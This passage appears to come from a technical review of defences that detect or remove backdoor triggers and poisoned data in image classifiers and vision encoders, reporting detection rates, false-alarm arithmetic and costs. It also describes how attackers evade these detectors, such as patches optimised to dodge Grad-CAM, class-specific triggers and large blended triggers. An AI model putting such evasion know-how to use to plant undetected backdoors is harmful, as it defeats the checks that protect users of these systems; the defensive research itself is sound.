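2. Cut the picture into segments with selective search, an algorithm that follows edges and patterns, and classify each segment. Keep the two most confident classes other than y.
3. Compute a Grad-CAM map for y and keep the area above 15 per cent of the map's maximum. Subtract the areas that matter for the other two classes to get narrower candidates. On a face with a trigger patch, this removes the face and leaves the patch.
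4. Paste each candidate region onto clean pictures (100 in the experiments) and count how many the network now puts in class y.
5. Fill the same region with an inert pattern, such as random noise, paste it onto the same clean pictures and record the network's average confidence.
6. Compare the two results with those for clean pictures.

The inert pattern is needed because a large region can change the network's prediction just by covering the object beneath it. Suppose a small sticker moves 95 of 100 clean pictures into class y, while an inert noise pattern of the same size leaves the network's average confidence at 0.9. Then the sticker's content must be causing the change. If a region that fills half the picture moves 60 of the 100, but noise of that size lowers the confidence to 0.3, the region may only be hiding the objects.

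To decide how many changed predictions are too many, Chou and colleagues plot clean pictures by confidence and number of changed predictions. At each level of confidence, they take the clean pictures with the most changed predictions and fit a curve through them. SentiNet flags a picture if it lies above the curve by more than a set tolerance, which they choose using the average distance of the clean pictures above the curve. The defender therefore needs clean pictures but no examples of attacks.

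Chou and colleagues report that SentiNet flags an average of 96.22 per cent of attacked pictures (the true positive rate) and passes 95.36 per cent of clean ones (the true negative rate). These averages are the means of the first five rows below.

| Network | Attack | True positive rate | True negative rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face recognition, weights altered after training | Trigger patch, noise as the inert pattern | 99.2% | 99.8% |
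| The same network | Trigger patch, checkerboard as the inert pattern | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Road signs, poisoned training data | Yellow flower | 85.0% | 86.9% |
| ImageNet classifier, unpoisoned | One evasion patch | 98.5% | 95.3% |
| The same network | Two evasion patches | 99.2% | 95.3% |
| The same network, video frames | Printed evasion patch | 93.7% | 90.2% |

Only one of the five rows in the average involves data poisoning, and it has the worst result. The network came from Gu and colleagues' road-sign experiments. It misclassified 134 of 145 stop signs with the flower on them, and SentiNet detected 114 of those (85 per cent), but SentiNet also flagged 19 of the 145 signs without a flower. Chou and colleagues think the Grad-CAM map was too coarse. It had 12 by 12 cells, compared with 16 by 16 for the face network, so the region SentiNet cut out often included parts of the sign. The 85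 per cent is a better guide to how well SentiNet detects poisoning than the average of 96, though it comes from one network and one trigger.

SentiNet is also slow. Chou and colleagues put the delay at about 2.5 seconds per picture, mostly for selective search, and consider this acceptable for face recognition but possibly too slow for driving. That figure assumes a faster implementation than theirs, which took another 2.5 seconds just to classify the pasted pictures.

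### SentiNet against an attacker who knows about it

Grad-CAM uses gradients, so an attacker can use gradients to change its map. Chou and colleagues found that noise over the whole picture could produce almost any map they wanted. When they restricted the noise to a patch, the map stayed near the patch and they could not move it elsewhere. They then optimised patches both to fool the classifier and to stay out of the Grad-CAM region. They made 40 patches for each balance between the two aims and pasted each onto 100 pictures. Even at the best balance, only about 10 per cent of attempts achieved both.

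These results are encouraging, but the tests used an unpoisoned network. A poisoner has more freedom than someone designing a patch for fixed weights, because the poisoner also influences how the network responds. For example, a poisoner could train the network to recognise the inert pattern. Chou and colleagues reply that the defender can choose the pattern after training. They also discuss two ways to mislead the segmentation step, which they argue would be difficult, but they did not test either.

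A simpler way around SentiNet is a trigger that works only on some classes. If a sticker affects only stop signs, and two of the 100 clean pictures are stop signs, pasting the sticker onto all 100 will change about two answers, so SentiNet would probably miss it. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that such triggers, and triggers in several separate pieces, may be a problem. Large patches can also evade SentiNet. When a semi-transparent patch covered more than about 35 per cent of the picture, it fell below SentiNet's boundary and still fooled the network about 90 per cent of the time.

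### How many alarms would be right

SentiNet's test sets contained about as many attacked pictures as clean ones. In use, attacks would be much rarer, so most alarms could be false. If a share p of incoming pictures carries an attack, then

share of alarms that are right = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR))

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. Suppose that one picture in 10,000 carries an attack, and consider a million pictures. A hundred of them are attacks, and SentiNet's average rate would catch about 96. Of the 999,900 clean pictures, it would flag 4.64 per cent, or about 46,400. Only 0.2 per cent of the alarms would be right, or one in 483.

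The rates for the poisoned road-sign network are worse, and only about one alarm in 1,500 would be correct. At the rates in the best row of the table, where SentiNet flagged one clean face in 400, one alarm in 26 would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag only about one clean picture in 10,400. Experiments with 400 clean pictures cannot measure a rate that low, because even a detector that flagged none of them could plausibly flag 0.7 per cent of clean pictures in a much larger sample.

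Screening can still be useful, but this limits what a defender can do with an alarm. A person could not review 46,400 pictures to find 96, but a false alarm rate of 5 per cent could be acceptable for a door-entry system that takes a second photograph after each alarm. With video, the defender can combine several frames. Chou and colleagues filmed a banana with and without a printed patch beside it, and a majority vote over every ten frames would have classified the whole clean video correctly and rejected the whole attacked one. They filmed only one banana and one patch, though, and consecutive frames look so alike that a detector may make the same mistake on all of them.

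### Februus

A defender can also repair every image instead of flagging suspicious ones. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) is intended for systems such as self-driving cars, which have to act on a sign even if it looks suspicious. It computes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class, cuts out the most influential region and replaces it with a grey box. A generative adversarial network (GAN) then fills the box with plausible content, and the backdoored classifier classifies the restored image.

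The GAN has a generator that fills the hole and two discriminators that distinguish real from generated content, one using the whole image and the other using the filled area. Doan and colleagues trained it on unlabelled images with randomly placed grey boxes, so it needs no knowledge of the trigger. Without the filling step, accuracy fell by as much as 10 per cent. For each task, they chose the largest cut that, after filling, lowered accuracy on clean images by less than 2 per cent.

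They poisoned 10 per cent of the training data for four tasks. The triggers, which they added digitally, were flowers, a Post-it note, small flags on shirts and a facial tattoo. Every attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time before the repair.

| Task | Attack success after repair | Accuracy on triggered pictures after repair | Clean accuracy before repair | Clean accuracy after repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
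| CIFAR-10 | 0.25% | 90.08% | 90.79% | 90.18% |
| German road signs | 0.00% | 96.64% | 96.78% | 95.13% |
| Belgian road signs | 0.12% | 96.98% | 97.04% | 95.60% |
| Faces | 0.00% | 91.78% | 91.86% | 91.79% |

These results are much better than the tests by Lin and colleagues would suggest. In those tests, Grad-CAM's rectangle undid the attack on VGG-16, the same architecture as the face network here, only 39 per cent of the time. This may be partly because Februus removes as large a region as it can while keeping clean accuracy acceptable, whereas Lin and colleagues drew the smallest rectangle around the edges in the map.

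Februus causes some clean pictures to be misclassified, because it cuts out the most influential region whether or not that region contains a trigger. On the German signs, the error rate for clean pictures rose from 3.2 to 4.9 per cent. If one picture in 10,000 were an attack, Februus would add about 16,500 errors per million pictures while stopping about 100 attacks. The same calculation for faces gives about 700 additional errors. Each repair took between 6 and 30 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. Doan and colleagues report 23.3 seconds for SentiNet on the same task, far more than Chou and colleagues' own estimate.

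Februus depends on the trigger being compact, because the GAN needs clean content around the hole to fill it in. On the German signs, accuracy began to fall once the trigger covered more than 14 per cent of the picture. At 25 per cent, accuracy was down to 80.61 per cent, although the attack success rate was still only 1.93 per cent. A trigger in two pieces had an attack success rate of only 0.32 per cent after repair. Doan and colleagues excluded triggers made of noise across the whole picture. Cutting out one region would also leave most of WaNet's warping in place.

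They also tested a trigger that worked for only some people, which SentiNet would probably miss. They poisoned pictures of 50 of the 170 people in the face dataset, and Februus reduced the attack success rate on those people from 97.95 to 15.24 per cent. Februus may do better than SentiNet here because it doesn't test whether the trigger works on other pictures. Cutting out more of each picture would have lowered the success rate further, but also reduced accuracy.

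An attacker who controls training, such as an outside supplier, can also penalise the network for any Grad-CAM response to triggered pictures, though one who only contributes pictures cannot. When Doan and colleagues tried this, a weak penalty had little or no effect on the repair. A strong penalty reduced clean accuracy and attack success, and the network's average confidence fell below 20 per cent, which might alert a defender. Other ways of tampering with explanations may work better.

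### LIME and noise in the picture

Experiments that use LIME to screen incoming images have mostly studied evasion attacks. Čiuladaitė's master's thesis at Vilnius University, *Dirbtinių neuroninių tinklų modelių paaiškinamumo ir intepretuojamumo tyrimai* (2025), compared LIME explanations of photographs before and after an evasion attack on an ordinary, unpoisoned VGG-16. She used projected gradient descent, which adds faint noise over the whole image in many small steps, either to make the network output the label "zebra" or to make it output any wrong label.

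Čiuladaitė inspected LIME explanations by eye for three photographs, of a fox, an ostrich and a bell pepper. On the originals, the superpixels with the largest coefficients mostly covered the animal or the pepper. After attacks targeting the class "zebra", these superpixels were scattered over the background, and all the coefficients were much smaller. The explanations changed less when the wrong class resembled the right one. When the network classified the fox as a coyote, LIME still highlighted the snout and ears. For the pepper classified as a pomegranate, she concluded that the explanation would not have helped anyone notice the attack.

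Her automatic detector used SHAP, a related method that hides groups of pixels and divides the credit for the classifier's output among them. She computed nine statistics of the SHAP values, such as their entropy and their three largest values, for 50 clean photographs and 100 attacked versions. She trained two standard classifiers on 80 per cent of these cases and tested them on the remaining 30. One caught 19 of the 20 attacked images and the other caught all 20, but each also flagged three of the ten clean ones, so their accuracies were 87 and 90 per cent. Labelling every image as attacked would have been 67 per cent accurate. She split the cases at random, so versions of the same photograph could appear in both the training and test sets, which may have made the task easier.

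A detector like this could fail on a poisoned network. Evasion noise spread the attribution over more of the image, so the classifiers learned to flag scattered explanations. A backdoor patch tends to concentrate the attribution in one place, so a photograph of a stop sign with a yellow sticker might look less suspicious by these statistics than a clean photograph. A trigger that covers the whole image might resemble the noise more closely, but testing that would require a backdoored network.

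### Masking tests in place of maps

Researchers looking for a screen that also catches whole-image triggers have begun to move away from saliency maps. In *BackdoorIDS*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a detector based on unusually concentrated attention can catch a patch but is less reliable when a pattern is blended over the entire image. They argue that with either kind of trigger, the network's response depends almost entirely on the trigger. Hiding parts of the image should therefore change the response little until enough of the trigger is hidden, at which point the response should change abruptly.

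BackdoorIDS screens images given to *vision encoders*, networks that turn a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that other software uses to classify or caption it. It divides the picture into a grid of 16 by 16 cells and masks one more cell at a time, in random order, until three quarters are masked, computing an embedding at each stage. A standard clustering algorithm then groups the embeddings, using a distance threshold equal to the average distance between the first five multiplied by a fixed factor. A clean picture's embeddings should change gradually and form one cluster. If there is more than one cluster, BackdoorIDS flags the picture.

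The attackers in these experiments trained or altered the encoder themselves, so they had more control than someone who only contributes images. Huang and colleagues put triggers on 5 per cent of the test images. For the last two columns, they counted every flagged clean image as an error.

| Attack and trigger | True positive rate | False positive rate | Clean accuracy without defence | Clean accuracy with BackdoorIDS |
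| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadEncoder, white square | 95.78% | 17.38% | 79.11% | 65.69% |
| Drupe, white square | 82.75% | 19.18% | 74.99% | 55.95% |
| BadCLIP on a ResNet-50, optimised patch | 93.08% | 28.38% | 57.48% | 42.49% |
| BadCLIP on a vision transformer, optimised patch | 95.84% | 25.76% | 61.39% | 46.92% |
| BadVision, blended over the whole picture | 97.00% | 23.78% | captioning task | captioning task |

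The most important result is for BadVision, where BackdoorIDS flagged 97 of 100 pictures with a whole-picture trigger, compared with 41 and 7 for the two older detectors. This is good evidence that masking can reveal a trigger that leaves no compact region to highlight, although it comes from one attack and one model. In the Drupe test, the backdoor worked on only 49 per cent of the missed pictures, so most of the misses were less dangerous than they sound.

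The false alarms are a serious problem, however. In the BadEncoder test about three quarters of the alarms were wrong, even though one picture in 20 had a trigger. If only one picture in 10,000 had a trigger, about one alarm in 1,800 would be right. The defender can reduce false alarms by using a coarser grid, but will then miss more triggers. With a grid of 8 by 8 cells, the false positive rate for BadCLIP on the vision transformer fell from 25.76 to 6.67 per cent and the true positive rate from 95.84 to 86.4 per cent. Strong JPEG compression made detection fail completely on the same model. Huang and colleagues tested compression and random noise, but not a trigger designed to fade gradually as the mask grows.

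BackdoorIDS took between 0.03 and 0.22 seconds per picture for the classification tasks and 3.2 seconds for captioning. *DetectViT* (2026) reduces the time by reading signals from inside a vision transformer, a network that splits a picture into patches and uses many "attention heads" to decide which patches to combine. It measures how much the heads agree and how much their spread of attention varies. On one attack, it was more than 300 times faster than a detector that needed up to 4.29 seconds to analyse altered copies of each picture. Saliency maps are often made from attention, so DetectViT uses the same kind of data as some explanations, but it doesn't have to locate the trigger. It needs access to the network's internals, which a customer using the network through another firm's interface does not have.

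*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents TRIM, a system that suits that customer because it needs only the predicted class. TRIM divides the image into segments with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network, and skips any segment that covers more than a quarter of the image, since it is likely to be the main object or background. It then replaces each remaining segment in turn with generated content and runs the classifier again. If the predicted class changes, TRIM marks the segment as suspicious. Finally, it fills in all the marked segments at once and returns the classifier's prediction for the repaired image. It also stores the appearance of the segments it has tested, so that it can reuse the result when a similar one appears.

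TRIM's central step is a form of the occlusion test. It computes no Grad-CAM map or LIME model, and the paper uses Grad-CAM only to illustrate its results. TRIM shares the occlusion test's weakness when either of two triggers is enough to cause the misclassification, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that it can miss triggers that interact in this way. In their test with two triggers, it still reduced the attack success rate from 91.56 to 3.45 per cent.

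Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced the average attack success rate from 97.94 to 3.77 per cent, but clean accuracy also fell, from 91.89 to 85.83 per cent. On ten ImageNet classes, the attack success rate fell from 78.45 to 5.06 per cent and clean accuracy from 81.58 to 76.81 per cent. Triggers that change from picture to picture were the hardest to remove, and their attack success rate was still 16.34 per cent after repair. The five attacks include a blended one, but the main results are for 3-by-3-pixel triggers, so they provide little evidence about patterns that cover the whole picture. It is unclear how a method that leaves large segments unchanged would remove such a pattern.

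TRIM's accuracy on clean pictures also depends heavily on its settings. In a test on ImageNet pictures with a 24-by-24-pixel patch, clean accuracy was 79.11 per cent without TRIM and between 24.9 and 78.5 per cent with it, depending on how much of the picture TRIM could alter and how readily it reused earlier decisions. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy say the method needs no clean pictures, but a defender without any would have trouble noticing that a setting had ruined the classifier. Speed depends on how the segments are filled. A simple filling algorithm takes 0.02 seconds per segment, while the diffusion model they use for larger pictures takes 5.87 seconds per fill, and these pictures have about 50 segments each.

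## Experiments that use explanations to find poison in the training set or the network

A screen has to check every picture for as long as the network is in use. A defender can also search for poison once, before deployment, in the training set or, if only the finished network is available, in the network itself.

### Activation clustering

Researchers who search a training set with explanations often compare their results with activation clustering, which uses none. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a backdoored network gives the same answer to a real speed limit sign and to a stop sign with a sticker, but for different reasons. The difference should be visible in the outputs of its last hidden layer. Their method has five steps:

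1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training picture through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Take one class at a time and reduce the activations to ten numbers per picture.
4. Split the class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each picture to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the assignment settles.
5. Decide whether one of the clusters is poison.

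The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters even when a class is clean. One rule compares their sizes. Clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, while classes with 15 per cent poison split 85/15. Another rule measures how well the clusters separate, but two poisoned classes scored no higher than clean ones. The most reliable rule was to retrain the network without a cluster and classify the removed pictures. If most of them get a label other than their own, the cluster is probably poison. This rule was right for all ten classes that Chen and colleagues tried, both with and without poison.

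With 10 per cent of each MNIST class poisoned, activation clustering sorted 99.97 per cent of the pictures correctly, compared with 58.6 per cent for clustering the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on American road signs with 15 or 33 per cent of the target class poisoned. The method doesn't require the defender to have any pictures known to be clean. These datasets were easy, though, and later researchers got much worse results with it on others.

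### Clustering relevance maps

Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022), in *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, kept the two clusters but replaced the activations with maps from layer-wise relevance propagation. For each picture they add up the relevance over the three colours and keep only the pixels that account for the top 99 per cent of it. They then compare two maps by their Gromov-Wasserstein distance:

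min over T of Σ |C(i, k) − C′(j, l)|² T(i, j) T(k, l)

C(i, k) is the distance between pixels i and k in one map, C′(j, l) is the distance between pixels j and l in the other, and T(i, j) is the amount of relevance matched between pixels i and j. The formula uses only distances within each map, so moving or rotating a highlighted sticker doesn't change the result. In an ordinary pixel-by-pixel comparison, the same sticker in two places would register as two unrelated patterns.

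The method does not decide whether a class contains poison. Schulth and colleagues assume that the defender already suspects one class and wants to know which of its pictures to remove. They tested it on 32-by-32 pictures of German traffic signs with a yellow-green sticker 3 pixels wide. In one attack, they put the sticker on signs for a limit of 50 and changed the labels to 80. In the other, the labels stayed correct. They distorted pictures of the target class to make them harder to recognise, so that the network would learn the sticker instead. The table gives the share of poisoned pictures each method found, followed by the share of clean pictures it wrongly flagged:

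| Poison in the target class | Labels | Activation clustering: found / false alarms | Heatmap clustering: found / false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33% | Changed | 90.8% / 3.3% | 99.9% / 0% |
| 15% | Changed | 99.3% / 27.5% | 100% / 0% |
| 10% | Changed | 96.2% / 13.8% | 92.9% / 0% |
| 5% | Changed | 20.7% / 40.1% | 90.8% / 0.1% |
| 2% | Changed | 0% / 46.0% | 0% / 46.1% |
| 33% | Correct | 97.2% / 0% | 98.7% / 0% |
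| 10% | Correct | 89.7% / 0% | 98.2% / 0% |
| 5% | Correct | 84.2% / 0.1% | 96.3% / 0% |
| 2% | Correct | 100% / 44.6% | 100% / 45.6% |

At 2 per cent both methods failed, although the backdoor with changed labels still worked every time. The 100 per cent in the last row is no better than the 0 per cent four rows above it, because in both cases k-means split the clean pictures roughly in half and all the poison happened to fall on one side. The failure at 2 per cent matters because attackers can work with such small shares. The 150 patched pictures that were enough for Tajalli and colleagues on CIFAR-10 would make up only about 3 per cent of a target class.

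Results also varied with the sticker's position and the choice of poisoned pictures. Schulth and colleagues repeated the correct-label attack ten times at 15 per cent poison. On average, activation clustering wrongly flagged 16.8 per cent of clean pictures, and heatmap clustering 0.02 per cent.

The advantage shrank for faint stickers. When the sticker changed pixel values by only 64 out of 255, with 33 per cent poison, heatmap clustering found 74.1 per cent of the poisoned pictures and activation clustering found 90.4 per cent, though heatmap clustering still raised fewer false alarms. Heatmap clustering also takes far longer to run. Schulth and colleagues changed both the input to the clustering and the distance measure, and did not try the relevance maps with an ordinary distance, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the maps.

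### Recovering the trigger from input gradients

Pooling the explanations of many pictures can reveal a trigger that no single map shows. Chan and Ong (2019), in *Poison as a Cure*, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels for every training picture, a close relative of the gradient map. They expect it to be large where the trigger is, because the neurons that respond to the trigger need large weights to outvote the evidence for the true class. Individual gradients are too noisy to show this. Chan and Ong therefore model the gradient z of a picture in the target class as

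z = θμ + g

where μ is the trigger's signal, θ is 1 for a poisoned picture and 0 for a clean one, and g is random noise with variance η at every pixel. If a share ε of the class is poisoned, averaging over the class gives

E[zzᵀ] = εμμᵀ + ηI

Multiplying this matrix by μ gives (ε‖μ‖² + η)μ, while multiplying it by any vector at right angles to μ gives only η times that vector. The trigger's signal is therefore the direction in which the gradients are strongest overall, and a standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, can find it. The full defence works as follows:

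1. For each class, find the strongest direction, measure how far each gradient points along it, and fit two clusters to the results. The class whose clusters lie furthest apart is the target class.
2. Recompute the gradients of the suspected pictures for every other label. The label that gives the strongest signal is the class the poisoned pictures came from.
3. Recompute the gradients of the whole target class for that source label and cluster again. The smaller cluster is the poison.
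4. Give the poisoned pictures their source label, add the recovered signal to pictures of every class except the target, and retrain for one epoch. The signal then no longer predicts the target class.

Chan and Ong tested this on CIFAR-10 with nine pairs of source and target class. They poisoned 10 per cent of the source class, or 500 pictures, which is 1 per cent of the training set. The trigger was either a single altered pixel or an unrelated photograph overlaid at 20 per cent opacity. The defence needed no clean reference pictures. These are averages over the nine pairs:

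| Trigger | Method | Poisoned pictures found | Clean pictures of the target class flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole-picture overlay | Input gradients | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| Whole-picture overlay | Activation clustering | 60.6% | 28.4% |
| One pixel | Input gradients | 94.8% | 0.8% |
| One pixel | Activation clustering | 75.4% | 25.3% |

For one pair, activation clustering found only 6.4 per cent of the pictures with the overlay. Chan and Ong suspect that CIFAR-10 classes such as cats and dogs produce activations too similar to separate. Their own method did well even with the overlay, although a map of one picture would have no compact region to highlight. But the overlay was the same photograph each time, and a trigger that changed from picture to picture would not produce a single direction.

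The first two steps identified the right classes in all 18 experiments. But every training set contained a backdoor, so the experiments do not show how often the defence would flag a class in a clean training set.

Retraining raised accuracy on triggered pictures of the source class from at most 16.6 per cent to between 81.4 and 98.2 per cent, and overall clean accuracy fell by no more than one point. With the one-pixel trigger, the attack still succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 2.0 per cent for spectral signatures, an older defence that removes pictures with outlying activations. That defence requires knowing the target class and roughly how much poison that class contains. Using gradients removed the need for this information but did not lead to a better repair.

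### Extracting the trigger before flagging pictures

In *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025) first train a network with one or two convolutional layers, simple enough that it learns the trigger more easily than the real classes. The suspects in each class are the 20 pictures that this network classifies most confidently. They average the suspects' input gradients to find the pixel with the most influence, then use a statistical test to compare its influence on the suspects with its influence on the least confidently classified pictures in the class. If the influence differs, the class may contain poison.

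To extract the trigger, they keep pixels that have a large average gradient and vary little across the suspect pictures, because a fixed trigger looks the same in every picture while the photographs beneath it differ. They paste the extracted pattern onto pictures from other classes and discard it if the network rarely reclassifies those pictures as the suspected class. For each pattern that passes, they train a small detector and run it on the training set. A person can inspect the extracted pattern to see what the detector responds to. The method needs no clean reference pictures, but it assumes that the trigger stays in one place, so it might miss Schulth and colleagues' randomly placed stickers.

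Aseervatham and colleagues ran 80 experiments on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet with 10 per cent poison. They compared their method with three defences that use no saliency maps, two of which, SCAn and AGPD, also had ten clean pictures per class. They report F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of poisoned pictures found with the share of flagged pictures that are poisoned.

| Attack | Variance-based | SCAn | AGPD | ABL |
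| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One target class, opaque trigger | 99.2 | 98.5 | 82.7 | 86.7 |
| One target class, 10–50% opacity | 93.9 | 90.1 | 81.4 | 81.1 |
| Every class a target, opaque trigger | 80.1 | 0.0 | 59.4 | 49.7 |
| Every class a target, 10–50% opacity | 45.3 | 0.2 | 52.6 | 26.7 |

For opaque triggers and one target class, the method scored 99.3 on CIFAR-10, so it flagged at most about 0.2 per cent of clean pictures. These attacks were unusually easy to spot, though. They moved a tenth of every class into the target class, which made it about twice as large as the others on CIFAR-10 and more than 20 times as large on TinyImageNet, so a defender could have found the poisoned class by counting labels.

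When every class was a target, poison made up only about a tenth of each class, and counting would not have helped. The variance-based method was still the best for opaque triggers, but it scored zero on TinyImageNet when triggers were at 10 per cent opacity.

### Cleaning with a few verified examples instead

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use no explanations. They assume that an expert has examined 22 pictures from the CIFAR-10 training set and confirmed that 20 are clean, two from each class, and two are poisoned. A separate network, trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers and places similar pictures close together. SAGE then estimates the probability that a training picture x is poisoned:

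p(x) = Σ exp(τ s(x, v)) g(v) / Σ exp(τ s(x, v)), summed over the verified pictures v

Here, s is the similarity of two pictures, g is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean picture, and τ controls how strongly the most similar pictures dominate. SAGE removes x if p(x) is at least 0.5. Checking 50,000 pictures takes four minutes.

Han and colleagues tested clean-label attacks, including three that use no trigger at test time. In each of those tests, they poisoned 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. SAGE found 480 to 500 of them on average and removed 270 to 510 clean pictures, or 0.5 to 1 per cent of all the clean ones. It reduced the attack success rate, which had ranged from 15 to 100 per cent, to at most 5 per cent. On TinyImageNet, it found only half of the poison.

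Clean-label backdoors were harder to remove. After cleaning, the attack success rate was 13 per cent for Narcissus and 27 to 46 per cent for three variants of another attack, compared with about 90 per cent or more without a defence. Activation clustering did better on Narcissus, reducing the success rate to 4 per cent, but hardly affected the three variants.

SAGE depends on the two verified poisons, which may be hard to get. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which professional annotators missed more than 86 per cent of poisons of this kind. They also discuss attackers who make their poisons less similar to the verified ones. An explanation-based method that needs no verified pictures could therefore be useful even if it were somewhat less accurate.

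Compared with activation clustering, explanations cut false alarms from more than 25 per cent to less than 1 per cent in Chan and Ong's experiments and found more of the poison. With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures, their method would have removed only about 40 clean ones. But activation clustering is now a weak standard of comparison, and none of the seven defences that Han and colleagues compared with SAGE uses explanations. Chan and Ong's poisons also had wrong labels and a shared trigger, which made them easier to find than those in the SAGE experiments. The explanation-based methods have no comparable results for poisons aimed at one unaltered test picture.

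### Comparing maps across classes

A defender without the training set can still compute a saliency map for every class the network knows. Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019), in *NeuronInspect*, do this on clean pictures, asking for example which pixels of an ordinary stop sign would most increase the score for each of the 43 classes. They expect the map for the attacker's target class to be unusual in three ways: it should highlight little, it should be smooth, and it should look the same for every picture. They measure these by the sum of the map's values, the amount of sharp change in it, and the number of highlighted pixels that differ between pictures. A weighted sum of the three gives one number f per class, and the anomaly index shows how far a class falls below the others:

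index = (median of f − f for this class) / typical deviation from the median

An index above 2 raises an alarm. Huang and colleagues trained 20 backdoored networks on German traffic signs with 1 per cent poison, using two trigger patterns at two positions and five sizes. NeuronInspect identified the correct target class in all 20, with an index between 3.0 and 4.0. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger for each class, identified only the correct class in 11 and took about ten times as long. NeuronInspect also found the target class in four backdoored digit networks, and in one with a translucent trigger over the whole picture, where the index was only 2.24.

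This is surprising, because clean pictures should leave the neurons that respond to the trigger inactive. Perhaps these neurons are still slightly active, and comparing all the classes reveals their weak signal. But the false alarm rate is almost unknown. Huang and colleagues tested only one clean network per dataset. Neither raised an alarm, with indices of 1.34 and 1.77, but two such results are compatible with a true false alarm rate of almost 80 per cent. The weights also differed between the two datasets, and a defender would have to choose them without knowing the target. In a test on one network, two of the three measures missed the backdoor when used alone, and the third found it but also flagged two classes that were not the target.

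Pilipenko, Nutfullin and colleagues (2023) got less encouraging results from a much larger test in *TrojanInterpret*. They used networks from a 2022 competition that provided 1,000 for training detectors and 1,000 for testing them, half of them with backdoors. They made test pictures that strongly or weakly activate a network, added random triggers and trained a classifier on the distribution of the saliency values. The detector's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen backdoored network higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The average AUC was 0.84 for triggers blended over the whole picture but only 0.57 for patches, probably because a small patch hardly changes the overall distribution. The defender also needs many networks already known to be clean or backdoored.

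### Making the trigger's outline visible

Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Rethinking interpretation*, produce one map for a whole class instead of one for each picture. They search for a single pattern that pushes the network towards the chosen class when subtracted from many different pictures. In each of 650 rounds, they average the gradients over 128 pictures, adjust the pattern and limit its overall size. They then use the network's activations to remove noise from the pattern and repeat the procedure. For an ordinary class, the result contains shapes typical of the object.

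Akhtar and Jalwana trained three backdoored VGG-16 networks on ImageNet. The maps of the target class contained a recognisable outline of the trigger, for example a Nike logo in the map for "castle". The defender needs a sample of ordinary pictures but none with the trigger. They presented the images as a case study, reported no detection or false alarm rates, and did not test invisible triggers.

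A defender who does not know the trigger might also fail to recognise its outline, just as many participants in Casper and colleagues' survey failed to recognise triggers in synthesised patterns. Each map takes about 19 minutes to produce, so checking all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about 13 days on one graphics card.

### Wrong labels without a trigger

All these searches rely on a trigger. In her master's thesis, *Detecting Data Poisoning Attacks in Medical Imaging*, Asgar (2025) instead changed the labels of chest X-rays and left the images unaltered. She extracted features from the explanations that clean and poisoned networks produced. The two groups of networks were clearly separate in a three-dimensional plot of these features, and a classifier trained on the features told them apart with an AUC of 0.86.

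This detector judges whole networks, so a hospital could not use it to find which labels to correct. Training it also requires examples of clean and poisoned networks. Its detection and false alarm rates depend on where the defender sets the threshold, so the AUC alone does not determine them. If the scores of clean and poisoned networks followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.86 would mean catching about 45 per cent of poisoned networks with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, or about 78 per cent with a false alarm rate of 22 per cent.

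The result suggests that wrong labels can change a network's explanations as a whole, even though Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps of individual mislabelled pictures hardly changed. But widespread wrong labels usually lower accuracy too, and a hospital with a few hundred reliably labelled X-rays could measure the drop directly. Explanations would be most useful here if they could detect wrong labels too few to affect accuracy noticeably.

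## Experiments that retrain a finished network with the help of explanations

The owner of a poisoned network can train a new one on cleaned data or continue training the old one until it stops responding to the trigger. Several groups have used explanations to decide what the network should unlearn. The method that relies most on LIME has improved robustness to evasion attacks, but its inventors have not tested it on a poisoned network.

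### LIME-guided refinement

Nayyem and colleagues take a trained classifier through a repeated cycle:

1. Run LIME on a set of pictures. The importance of feature j is the size of its coefficient, |βⱼ|.
2. Flag feature j as "spurious" if it meets any of the three criteria described earlier: a large |βⱼ|, a large gradient |∂f/∂xⱼ|, or a βⱼ that varies a lot between altered copies of the picture. Each criterion has its own threshold. Pool the flagged features from all the pictures in a set F.
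3. Retrain the network to rely less on the features in F.
4. Run LIME on the retrained network, update F and repeat until robustness stops improving.

Step 3 can combine three measures. Masking sets the features in F to zero in the training pictures. A gradient penalty discourages the network from reacting to small changes in those features. Adversarial training adds pictures altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The full loss is

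L = L_task + αL_adv + λ(1/|F|) Σ over j in F of ‖∂f/∂xⱼ‖²

L_task is the ordinary training loss, L_adv is the loss on the altered pictures, |F| is the number of flagged features, and α and λ set the balance.

Pooling the features is awkward for images because LIME divides each picture into its own superpixels, so superpixel 7 in one picture doesn't correspond to superpixel 7 in the next. If F lists pixel positions instead, masking blanks out the same positions in every picture. That could remove a trigger that always sits in the bottom right corner, but not one that moves around. The cycle also takes a lot of computation. With LIME's default of 1,000 masks, explaining the CIFAR-10 training set once takes roughly ten times as much computation as 30 epochs of ordinary training.

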